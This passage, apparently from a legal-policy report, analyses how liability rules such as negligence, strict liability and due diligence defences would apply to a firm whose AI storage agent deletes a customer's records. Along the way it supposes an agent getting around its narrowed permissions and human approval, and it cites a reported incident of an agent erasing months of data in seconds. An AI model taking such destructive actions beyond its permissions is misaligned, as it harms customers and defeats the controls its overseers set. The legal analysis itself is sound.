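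On this reading, the logistics firm probably would not need the second system, and it could dispute the need for human approval. Judge Conner's version of "all necessary measures" may be more lenient than "reasonably practicable", although the phrase sounds harsher, because it has no rule that costs must be *grossly* disproportionate. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has largely replaced Warsaw, requires "all measures that could reasonably be required" when an airline defends a claim for delay, evidently because its drafters preferred to write down what courts were already doing.

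### Impossibility, and where "feasible" belongs

At the strictest end of the scale, the firm would have to prove that preventing the harm was impossible. It would need all three precautions, however expensive, and could still lose if another precaution, or not using the agent, would have saved the records.

| Standard | Narrower permissions | Human approval | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (*B* < *P* × *L*) | Yes | No | No |
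| Reasonably practicable | Yes | Yes, if "gross" means more than 1.67 times the benefit | Only if "gross" means more than 37.5 times |
| All suitable measures (majority view) | Yes | If the trade or ordinary care calls for it | If the trade or ordinary care calls for it |
| All necessary measures, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All necessary measures, as Conner read them | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
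| Impossibility | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the firm may still lose |

Under the proposal, the steps a deployer must take depend on what it knew and could afford. Taken literally, "could afford" would require a rich firm to spend €60,000 on a second system to save €1,600. A poor firm could skip the €10,000 approval step, leaving its customers with the extra risk.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) avoids both results. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), it tells inspectors to ignore whether an operator can afford a precaution and to hold operators of every size to the same standard. Inspectors do count the operator's costs, including lost profit, so the logistics firm could include the cost of the delay while an agent waits for approval. "Could afford" would work better if it meant that the cost was not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

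Judging a firm by "what it knew" has a similar weakness, because a firm benefits from not reading security bulletins. ONR expects operators to assess every reasonably foreseeable risk within their control, whether or not they thought of it. With both corrections, "every feasible step" means much the same as "reasonably practicable". This is a demanding standard, but a careful firm can meet it, and British courts have more than seventy years' experience with it. A legislature that wanted this result would do better to copy the British wording than to rely on "feasible".

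### Judging the risk after the accident

The firm chose its precautions when the risk was 5%, but the court judges them after the records are gone, when a precaution that would have saved €400,000 seems worth almost any price. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that this hindsight is especially harmful with AI. When a machine breaks, engineers can usually find the part that failed and say whether anyone should have expected it. If nobody can reconstruct why an AI model failed, a court may infer from the accident alone that a precaution was missing.

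If the judge, having just heard about the deletion, overestimates every risk in the table by a factor of ten, human approval appears to save €60,000 a year and passes even Hand's test. The second system appears to save €16,000, so its ratio of cost to savings falls from 37.5 to 3.75. A court that requires precautions costing up to ten times what they save would then hold the firm liable for leaving it out.

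Courts must judge how likely a risk was as it stood before the accident. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey said that courts must weigh that likelihood against the cost of eliminating the risk. In that case, a flash fire killed a contractor's employee who was cleaning a paint booth at a car factory, after the contractor's staff had broken several safety rules at once. The House of Lords held that the car maker did not have to guard against a combination of breaches it had no reason to expect.

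This rule is easier to state than to follow, and a reversed burden makes it harder still because the firm must overcome the impression the accident has made on the judge. A risk assessment dated before the accident would help. It should list the precautions the firm rejected and its reasons, since the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reduces the whole test to two questions, what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it.

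### A standard that keeps moving

Regulators usually avoid this arithmetic by looking at good practice. HSE expects companies to follow recognised good practice where it exists, or to show that their own method works at least as well. There may be none for a new technology, and most deployers of agents are in this position. Companies without an established practice should follow whatever comes closest, then compare the cost and benefit of anything more they could do.

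Deployers cannot safely copy one another, either. Alitalia argued that it was as careful as most airlines at Kennedy Airport, and Judge Conner replied by quoting Hand's remark from an earlier case that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. But HSE warns its inspectors that a precaution does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. A deployer could read both statements and still not know whether it needed the second system.

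Falling prices can oblige a firm to buy a safeguard without any change in the law. The second system saves €1,600 a year, so the firm would have to buy it once its price fell to €3,200 at a factor of two, or to €16,000 at a factor of ten. New knowledge can have the same effect by showing that a risk is larger than anyone thought. Htin argues that each newly discovered way for an AI system to fail should change what the law requires, and that developers should have to fix known flaws quickly because software updates are cheap.

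The argument applies to deployers too, at least for settings they control. HSE accepts that it may not be reasonable to bring an old factory up to modern standards, but a firm can usually change an agent's permissions in an afternoon. The court should therefore judge the firm by what was feasible on the night of the deletion, not when it bought the agent. The firm also needs some time to react. If researchers published a flaw on Monday morning and the agent deleted the records that night, the firm could reasonably say it had not had time to act, but that would be a poor excuse three months later.

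### Whether the firm should have used the agent at all

A deployer can always remove the risk by leaving the agent switched off. If that always counts as a feasible step, no deployer can prove that it took every feasible step, and the proposal becomes strict liability. If it never counts, a deployer could avoid liability for using a very unreliable agent for trivial purposes, provided it took the other available precautions.

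The gross-disproportion test gives odd results when applied to this choice. Suppose the agent saves the firm €30,000 a year in storage costs. After paying €13,000 for narrower permissions and human approval, the firm is €17,000 better off, and a 0.5% risk remains, with an expected loss of €2,000. Giving up the agent would therefore cost the firm €17,000 to avoid an expected loss of €2,000, a ratio of 8.5. The firm could keep the agent if the disproportion factor were three, but would have to give it up if the factor were ten, even though the agent's net savings far exceed the expected loss.

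Safety regulators treat the decision to stop an activity separately from the choice of precautions. HSE accepts that some accidents will happen even when a company has done everything reasonably practicable, because only stopping the activity would remove the risk entirely. ONR expects the operator of an ageing nuclear facility to stop if the risk is intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative. Civil courts could judge the decision to deploy by simply comparing costs and benefits, and keep the stricter test for precautions. The firm in the example could then use its agent. If the agent saved only €14,000 a year, the firm should not have used it, because it would be exposing its customer to an expected loss of €2,000 for a net gain of €1,000.

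A narrower alternative will often be more useful than this all-or-nothing choice. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it, for instance by switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn. The logistics firm could let the agent move old records to cheaper storage and leave deletion to an employee. If this achieved most of the savings, the firm would struggle to justify letting the agent delete anything.

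### A failure that no known precaution would have stopped

Suppose the firm narrowed the agent's permissions and required human approval for every deletion, but the agent got around both through an undiscovered flaw in the storage software that no checking system on the market would have caught.

The firm wins under Hand's test because it left out no precaution worth its cost. It also wins under the British test if it can prove these facts. Most Italian judges would require more than proof that the flaw was unforeseeable, but the firm could also show that no precaution its trade required would have worked. It would probably lose on the minority's strict reading of Article 2050. It would also lose under an impossibility test that counted leaving the agent switched off as a possible precaution.

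Before accepting that no precaution would have worked, a court should ask whether the deployer could have prevented the loss, even if it couldn't have prevented the failure. Nobody could have fixed an unknown flaw, but a copy of the records stored out of the agent's reach would have made the deletion harmless, whatever caused it. Judge Conner thought a robbery was foreseeable even though, as Alitalia pointed out, no armed robber had ever struck an airline cargo warehouse at Kennedy Airport. A silent alarm would have been useful whatever disguise the robbers wore. Similarly, a deployer may know that agents sometimes delete things they shouldn't, even if it can't foresee a particular flaw.

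If the firm kept a separate copy and the same unknown flaw destroyed that too, the firm should win under the proposal. The customer would then bear the whole €400,000, unless the law made deployers pay even when they had taken every care.

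## Strict liability, under which proof of care does not help

Because care is no defence under strict liability, the customer would recover its €400,000 even if an unknown flaw destroyed both the records and the firm's separate copy. Evidence of the firm's permission settings, approval step and risk assessment would not change the result, whereas under a reverse burden the firm would win with that evidence. The firm is liable under both rules if it was careless or if nobody can tell whether it was, so the outcomes differ only when the firm can prove its care.

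Under strict liability, the customer must still prove the loss and the agent's part in it. Most strict rules also leave a few defences that don't depend on the defendant's care, such as an overwhelming natural disaster or the claimant's own carelessness.

German traffic law applies both rules to the same accident. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car is whoever runs it for their own purposes. The keeper must pay for the injuries and damage the car causes in operation unless the cause was *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. Suppose a tyre bursts without warning and the car hits a cyclist. The driver owes nothing if she proves that she drove properly and could not have noticed the weak tyre, but the keeper owes compensation however well he maintained the car.

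### Blasting, employees, dogs and cars

Legislatures and courts reserve strict liability for particular relationships and activities, so a court that wanted to apply it to AI agents would look for the closest match.

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes these as unusual activities that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. An agent that tidies up storage fits this description poorly, because two cheap precautions cut its risk from 5% to 0.5% a year and the harm is financial. The activity is also not unusual, since banks, retailers and airlines are using agents in more and more of their operations, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

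An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this doctrine to AI agents acting for their designers or users. The comparison is attractive because a deployer, like an employer, gives instructions, grants access and profits from the work. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, usually by being careless, and it is not obvious what carelessness means for software. A court could judge the agent's conduct, regardless of the firm's own care, by asking whether a reasonable employee with the same instruction would have deleted the records. A reasonable employee probably would not have, so the customer would win without learning anything about the firm's precautions. But if the storage software had wrongly labelled the records as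 duplicates, a careful employee might have deleted them too, and the customer would lose.

An employer is not usually liable for an employee's private ventures. Deleting records to save money is doing the assigned job badly, so it would count as part of the work. An agent that used the firm's account to rent computers for a purpose nobody assigned would be a harder case. Some countries are more lenient. German employers, for example, can avoid this liability in claims outside contract by proving that they chose and supervised the employee carefully, which is a reverse burden of proof.

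Animals also resemble agents in that their keepers do not choose each thing they do. In the traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. This knowledge test is hard to apply to agents, because thousands of firms may run identical copies, and each deployer can arguably learn something about its own copy from a published incident involving another. German law distinguishes animals by purpose. The keeper of a pet is strictly liable, but the keeper of a farm animal or other domestic animal kept for business can avoid liability by proving proper supervision. A storage agent is kept for business, so the German comparison again leads to a reverse burden.

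Cars are perhaps the best model for a legislature. They are common and useful, one party builds them and another decides where they go, and some accidents happen even when everyone is careful. But legislatures made keepers of cars strictly liable mainly because cars kill and injure people. The German statute covers injury and damage to physical things, and it caps what the keeper owes, with caps twice as high when an automated driving function caused the accident. Most agents only move data and money, so applying the car rule to them would extend it to kinds of loss it has never covered.

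For the deleted records, the closest comparison is an employer's liability for its employees, which courts could apply without a new statute. Doing so would make the firm's care irrelevant, which is a large step to take by analogy.

### Care and activity

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Shavell separates the decision about how carefully to do something from the decision about how much of it to do. For example, a firm can reduce the harm from its agents by restricting their permissions or by using fewer of them.

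Let *z* be the amount of activity, here the number of agents in use. Let *x* be the spending on care per agent, *l*(*x*) the expected loss per agent at that level of care, and *b*(*z*) the total benefit to the firm. If nobody else benefits, society's net gain is

*b*(*z*) − *z*[*x* + *l*(*x*)].

The best level of care, *x*\*, minimizes *x* + *l*(*x*). The firm should then keep adding agents until the next one would be worth less than *x*\* + *l*(*x*\*), the full cost of running it.

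Under strict liability, the firm pays for both care and accident losses, so its profit equals the expression above and it chooses the right level of care and the right number of agents. Under a fault rule that requires care of *x*\*, the firm also takes the right amount of care, because doing so avoids liability. But it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its profit is *b*(*z*) − *zx*\*. It therefore uses too many agents, adding them until the next one would be worth less than *x*\*.

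At the prices given earlier for the three precautions, the logistics firm under strict liability would buy only the narrower permissions. These cost €3,000 a year and leave a 2% risk of losing €400,000, an expected loss of €8,000, for a total of €11,000. Adding human approval would bring the total to €15,000, and with no precautions it would be €20,000. If the agent saves the firm only €6,000 a year, the firm will not deploy it, and should not, because the agent would cost more than it saves.

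A fault rule that required only the narrower permissions would change the firm's decision. The firm would pay €3,000 a year plus the cost of keeping evidence of its care. If that evidence cost less than €3,000 a year, the firm would deploy the agent at a profit. The customer would bear the expected loss of €8,000, and society would be €5,000 worse off, before counting the cost of the evidence. Reversing the burden of proof would not solve this problem, because the firm is already careful. It helps a court find out whether a firm took care, but the loss here comes from using an agent whose total costs exceed its benefits even with care.

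In principle, a court could also ask whether the firm should have used the agent at all. Shavell assumes that courts mostly do not, because they would need to know what the activity was worth to the defendant, which only the defendant knows.

The result changes again if "every feasible step" includes human approval, as it probably would under the British test of reasonable practicability. The firm would then have to spend €13,000 a year on precautions to win in court. Buying only the narrower permissions and paying the customer whenever the agent deleted the records would cost €11,000 on average. Because this is cheaper, the firm would skip the approval step and, as under strict liability, would not deploy the €6,000 agent. Complying would become the cheaper choice only if legal fees and other penalties for losing reached about €100,000 per case. A very demanding standard of care can therefore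 produce the same behaviour as strict liability, with the added expense of a trial about feasible steps.

Shavell's argument for strict liability is weaker in this example because the customer can also take precautions, such as keeping its own copy of the records, and has less reason to do so if the firm always pays. A defence based on the customer's carelessness solves most of this problem, but it does not influence how many records the customer entrusts to the firm. Shavell showed that no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right level of activity.

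The customer also has a contract with the firm. If the customer knew about the agent and the 2% risk, it could demand €8,000 a year off the price, and the firm would face the full €11,000 even under a fault rule. In practice the customer may not know that an agent is handling its records, or how often such agents fail. A stranger has no price to negotiate, so the argument for strict liability is strongest for people who never dealt with the deployer.

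### Two American proposals from 2026

Strict liability has moved from economics journals into draft legislation, though the drafts impose it on developers. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks want liability to take the place of new safety rules, and they think existing law is enough. Eastland found legal experts less sure, partly because so few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by an agent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the insurance report, warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

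In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that any US state could adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) covers frontier developers, defined as companies that control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill classes developing and releasing such a model as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer is strictly liable if the model causes any of these:

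- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months

Deaths and injuries can also add up over twelve months, so one company's models could reach the threshold through many small accidents. The €400,000 claim is far below the threshold. Even if lost records count as property, the same model would have to cause a couple of thousand losses of that size in a year to reach it. The infrastructure threshold has no figure, and a single agent at a water company might reach it without injuring anyone.

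The developer cannot defend itself by proving that it took care, or by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It can still deny that its model caused the harm, or argue that its contribution was too remote. A company that releases a model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it, is strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release. Claimants have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. If several developers contributed to a model, each owes the claimant the full amount and can recover a share from the others.

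The bill exempts deployers unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer and share its management. It also voids contracts that make a deployer reimburse the developer. The exemption applies only to claims under the bill, so a state could adopt the bill and still make deployers prove under another law that they took care.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives two main reasons for strict liability. The first is that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories control the evidence. A reverse burden would solve that problem equally well. The second is that frontier AI remains highly risky even with safeguards. This reason supports strict liability specifically, because under a reverse burden the victims would bear the loss if the developer proved it had taken care.

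Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, a developer could not avoid liability by proving that it had tested the agent thoroughly. Because the draft is aimed at developers, a claim against the logistics firm would presumably still depend on ordinary law.

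A developer's care still matters under other American bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a fault rule that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Their bill also covers those who operate agents and includes both criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield even a careless frontier developer from liability for critical harms, provided it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

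### Deployers who cannot pay

Strict liability makes a firm careful only if the firm expects to pay. Suppose the logistics firm has assets of €80,000. When the agent destroys €400,000 worth of records, the firm goes bankrupt and the customer gets €80,000 at most. Each precaution therefore saves the firm much less than it saves the customer. The table shows what the firm expects to spend each year, assuming the fault rule requires only narrower permissions and the firm must prove it had them.

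| Rule | No precautions | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €4,000 | €4,600 |
| Fault rule with the burden on the firm | €4,000 | €3,000 plus the cost of proof |

Under strict liability, the firm saves €600 by taking no precautions. It will also deploy the agent worth only €6,000, and the customer will bear most of an expected loss of €20,000. Under the fault rule, the firm buys the narrower permissions as long as proof costs less than €1,000 a year, because the precaution frees it from all liability. Shavell reached the general result in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A reverse burden can therefore make a small deployer take more care than strict liability would, if proof is cheap.

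Compulsory insurance is the usual reply. An insurer that covered the whole €400,000 would have to charge at least €20,000 a year if the firm took no precautions, and €8,000 if it narrowed the agent's permissions. With the €3,000 cost of that precaution, the firm would again face a total of at least €11,000 and would leave the €6,000 agent switched off. Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and compare it with the cover that drivers must carry. They also expect insurers to tie premiums to safety standards and certification. But if the insurer cannot check the agent's permissions, it will charge every firm the same, and a firm that skips the precaution will save €3,000.

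Another reply is to let victims sue a richer defendant. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that victims will go uncompensated if they can sue only small, hostile actors with limited funds, and that the law should hold liable those best able to prevent misuse and pay for it. Under the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, deployers may be liable for misusing or modifying an AI system, but they could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

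### Losses nobody can insure

Insurers can cover a risk cheaply when losses are independent. If a thousand firms each have a 2% chance of losing €400,000 in a year, an insurer can expect about twenty claims, or €8 million, and set its premiums to match. But many firms use agents built on the same few models, and Weil and colleagues warn that one model's failure could affect many applications at once. A faulty update might cause all thousand losses on the same night, for a total of €400 million. For the worst disasters, such as the failure of an AI system controlling critical infrastructure, they mention damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than anyone can insure.

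Weil and colleagues propose larger punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, for conduct that risked an uninsurable catastrophe. Courts could impose them after a near miss, while the company still exists. If near misses are a hundred times as common as the disaster, charging a hundredth of the disaster's cost for each one makes the company's expected payment the same as if it had to pay for the disaster in full. But a judge would have to estimate the likelihood and size of a disaster that never happened, and the charge might still bankrupt a small deployer.

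A legislature can instead cap strict liability at an amount insurers will cover, as Germany does for cars. The cap keeps insurance available but leaves victims to bear part of a very large loss. The Future of Life Institute's bill neither caps compensation nor requires insurance. It therefore relies on frontier developers being able to pay for catastrophes that, according to the bill, deployers cannot absorb or insure against.

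### Useful agents left switched off

A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI treats lost innovation as the strongest argument against strict liability. It responds that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so an AI system whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable. This is Shavell's argument about activity levels, and it applies equally to deployers.

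The answer assumes that whoever pays for the harm also collects the benefits. Suppose an agent saves the logistics firm €9,000 a year and lets customers retrieve their records faster, which is worth €4,000 to them. The agent is worth €13,000 in all and costs €11,000, so the firm should use it. Under strict liability it won't, unless it can charge customers at least €2,000 for the faster service. A storage firm can probably raise its prices a little. A hospital using an agent to spot disease outbreaks would find it much harder to charge everyone who avoided infection as a result. Where benefits spread widely, a fault rule may do less damage, because strict liability makes the deployer pay for all the harm when it receives only part of the benefit.

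### Strict up to a limit

A legislature can also combine the two rules. An earlier proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems and a rebuttable presumption of negligence for harm caused by somewhat less capable ones. A court would then have to decide which category a system belonged to before it knew what each party had to prove.

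The Montreal Convention on international air travel imposes strict liability on airlines up to a limit and reverses the burden of proof above it. Article 21 applies when an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving the aircraft, kills or injures a passenger. For roughly the first $200,000 of each passenger's proven losses, the airline cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Above that limit, it avoids liability if it proves that the harm was not due to its negligence or that of its staff and agents, or that a third party alone was to blame. Since December 2024, the exact limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies. The passenger's own carelessness can reduce the compensation both below and above the limit. The treaty also requires member countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance.

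Suppose a similar law set the limit for AI agents at €100,000. After the deletion, the logistics firm would pay the first €100,000 however careful it had been, and would have to prove its care to avoid paying the other €300,000. If narrower permissions were enough to prove care, running the agent would cost the firm €3,000 for the permissions and an expected €2,000 in strict liability, plus the cost of proof. The firm might still deploy the agent, which is worth €6,000 to it. At a limit of €200,000, the expected strict liability would double to €4,000, and the firm would leave the agent switched off.

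A customer who lost records worth €20,000 would be paid under either limit without a dispute over permissions. The firm would need its evidence of care only for rare, large claims.

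## Due diligence as a duty and as a defence

Due diligence is the care a responsible organisation takes to find, prevent and correct foreseeable harm. It becomes the issue in court whenever a firm's liability depends on how careful it was. A legislature can make diligence a duty, in which case the accuser usually has to prove that the firm neglected it, or a defence, which the firm has to prove.

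Suppose the logistics firm says it tested its storage agent before using it, but a former employee says it did not. No record survives, and the judge finds both accounts equally believable. The customer loses if the law imposes a duty to test, because the customer must prove the breach, but the firm pays the €400,000 if testing is a defence, because the firm must then prove that it tested.

A duty also applies before anything goes wrong. A regulator could fine the firm for skipping the test even if the agent never deleted a file, whereas the firm needs a defence only once somebody has sued or charged it. But a breach of duty does not always entitle the victim to compensation. Germany's supply-chain law of 2021 required large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers, but breaking its rules did not in itself make a company liable to the victims.

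The proposal for AI agents is a due diligence defence with a demanding standard. Legislatures and courts have created milder versions for more than a century, in both compensation claims and criminal law.

### Choosing and supervising a helper

German employers have had such a defence since 1900. Section 831 of the Civil Code (translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, 2021) makes anyone who uses another person for a task liable for damage that the helper unlawfully causes while doing it. The employer is not liable if it proves that it took reasonable care in choosing the helper and, where the job called for it, in providing equipment and managing the work. It also avoids liability if it proves that the damage would have happened even with that care.

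A large employer does not have to prove this for every worker. In *BGHZ 4, 1* (1951), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered an accident on a country estate. The manager had sent a sixteen-year-old labourer to fetch petrol with a horse, which bolted and seriously injured somebody. A lower court held the owner liable because he had not concerned himself with the trip. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, holding that he had to prove only that he had chosen and supervised the manager carefully, though he also needed a sound general system of supervision, and a gap in that system would count as his own negligence. Critics had objected that this approach let wealthy businesses escape liability while victims were left with a manager who could not pay.

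An AI agent is not a person, so section 831 would not cover the deleted records directly. If a legislature extended it to software, the logistics firm might prove that it had carefully chosen the IT manager who set up the agent, and say very little about the agent's permissions. To prevent that defence, a law on AI agents would have to require proof of care with the agent itself.

*Vicarious Liability* (Wicke, 2012) reports that the defence hardly ever plays a role in practice, because German judges have found many ways around it. Spanish judges have made a similar presumption of fault almost impossible to rebut. A legislature that writes a diligence defence may therefore end up with something close to strict liability if judges think that employers, or deployers, ought to pay.

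### Proving that data was secure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering their cost and the state of the art. If a breach of the regulation causes damage, the controller must pay compensation, but Article 82(3) gives it a defence if it proves that it is not in any way responsible for what caused the damage.

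In July 2019 the Bulgarian press reported that hackers had broken into the national revenue agency's computers and published personal data from them. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

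On her appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judgment, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), put the burden on the agency to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its value if victims had to prove that the measures were inappropriate. They did not impose strict liability. A successful attack does not prove that security was poor, because the GDPR aims to reduce the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it.

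The court required national judges to look at how the measures worked in practice as well as at what the controller intended, and barred them from treating an expert's report as automatically sufficient. A controller can escape liability by proving that any security failing of its own did not cause the damage, but not merely by showing that criminals carried out the attack.

Accidental destruction of personal data also counts as a breach, so this ruling could help people whose details were in the deleted records. If the logistics firm was a controller, it would have to prove that its security was appropriate, and a consultant's certificate would not be enough by itself. The judge would want to know what the agent was able to delete that night. If the firm only stored the data on its customer's behalf, it would be a processor under the GDPR. Processors have the same duty of security and can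 use the same exemption, but the court ruled on the burden of proof only for controllers.

In *Natsionalna agentsia*, the court required a claimant to prove only an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. A week later, in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, it said that liability under Article 82 also depends on fault, which judges presume until the controller disproves it. *One Two Three Fault*, a commentary on the rulings of that month, describes their reasoning as slightly inconsistent and predicts problems in later cases. The inconsistency would rarely affect a case about security, since a controller that proves its measures were appropriate has disproved both infringement and fault.

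### A list written for AI

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose a regulation on civil liability for AI (European Parliament, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020). It attached a draft in which it tried to spell out what diligence with an AI system involves. The Commission instead proposed the narrower AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. The Parliament's draft is still the closest any legislature has come to writing out the defence that deployers would need.

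The draft applied to "operators", including anyone who benefits from an AI system's operation and has some control over its risks. The logistics firm would be one. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, with no defence of due diligence. For all other systems, Article 8 presumed fault and let the operator disprove it. The operator had to prove either that somebody had activated the system without the operator's knowledge, despite reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this, or that it had done all four things in the table. The preamble offered easier ways to prove three of the four.

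| What the operator had to do | What the logistics firm could produce | Shortcut in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Select a suitable system for the task | Its comparison of rival agents, and tests on storage work | The agent has a recognised certificate |
| Put it duly into operation | The instruction and the permission settings | None |
| Monitor its activities | Records of who checked the agent and how often | The firm monitored regularly and told the manufacturer about irregularities |
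| Install all available updates | The update history | The firm installed every update |

The requirement without a shortcut is probably the most important one for the deleted records. Narrower permissions reduced the risk more than any other precaution the firm considered. It is unclear whether "duly" also requires human approval of deletions, because the preamble says only that the care expected should match the type of system, the rights at stake, and the likelihood and size of the harm.

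Monitoring offers limited protection against an agent that acts quickly. The agent in the PocketOS incident lost three months of data in nine seconds. An employee who read the logs every morning would be monitoring the agent faithfully, but would learn of such a deletion several hours too late.

The rule on updates could even penalise a firm for being careful. Suppose the developer releases an update on Monday and the firm tests it for a week before installing it. If the old version deletes the records on Wednesday, the firm has not installed all available updates and may lose its defence. If the firm had installed the update immediately and the update had caused the deletion, the firm would have met this requirement.

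Article 8(3) required even a diligent operator to compensate the victim if a third party, such as a hacker, had interfered with the agent and either could not be traced or could not pay. The customer might not be able to claim for lost business records, because the draft covered damage to property and certain serious non-physical harm, and the loss might count as neither.

### Diligence as a defence to a crime

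Canada's Supreme Court created a general defence of due diligence in *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and prosecutors charged the city with polluting nearby water. Until then, judges had mostly chosen between requiring proof of a guilty mind, which is nearly impossible against a large organisation, and convicting without regard to fault. The court ruled that the prosecution must prove the pollution beyond reasonable doubt, and that the defendant can then avoid conviction by proving it more likely than not that it took all reasonable care. An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is also a defence, as Libman, an Ontario judge, explains.

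Canadian lawyers call offences of this kind "strict liability", even though care is a defence, and use "absolute liability" for offences where it is not. Canadian law moves the burden of proof to the defendant because the defendant is usually the only one who knows what it did to avoid the harm. German judges gave the same reason in the fowl-pest case.

Britain reached a similar result by statute. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others affected by the work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 40, a defendant must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. If an agent directing forklifts in a warehouse sent one into a worker, the prosecution would have to prove that the company had exposed the worker to a risk. The company would then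 have to prove that further precautions were not reasonably practicable.

The Bribery Act 2010 applies the idea to crimes committed by others. Under section 7, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it. The company's only defence is to prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such conduct. Since September 2025, it has also been an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud by its employees, agents and others who provide services for it. An organisation counts as large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. It has a defence if it proves that its fraud-prevention procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none.

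These last two offences would rarely cover an AI agent acting on its own. Both require a crime by an associated person, and software is not a person and cannot be dishonest in the legal sense. If an employee told an agent to send false invoices, the company could be liable for failing to prevent the employee's fraud. But if the agent invented the invoices itself, there would probably be no crime by an associated person for the company to have failed to prevent.

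### How defendants lose

Few companies have tested the bribery defence in court. According to Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018), Skansen Interiors was the first company to plead not guilty to a section 7 charge, more than six years after the Bribery Act came into force.

Skansen refurbished offices and had about 30 employees, who all worked in one room. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million with the help of bribes that its managing director had arranged for a project manager at the client's property adviser. The company paid £10,000 of the bribes. A new chief executive grew suspicious, started an investigation and stopped a further payment of £29,000. Skansen then dismissed the managing director and reported the matter to the police.

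*The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by Skansen's own lawyers Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, describes the company's defence. Skansen argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate controls and that everyone knows bribery is wrong. It had general policies on honesty, one of them displayed on the office walls, and several people had to approve each invoice. It had also stopped the largest bribe. The prosecution replied that Skansen had few records from the time, had put nobody in charge of preventing bribery, had not checked that staff read its policies and had not responded to the new Act. The jury convicted in February 2018. Because the company had no assets left, the judge could only impose an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment.

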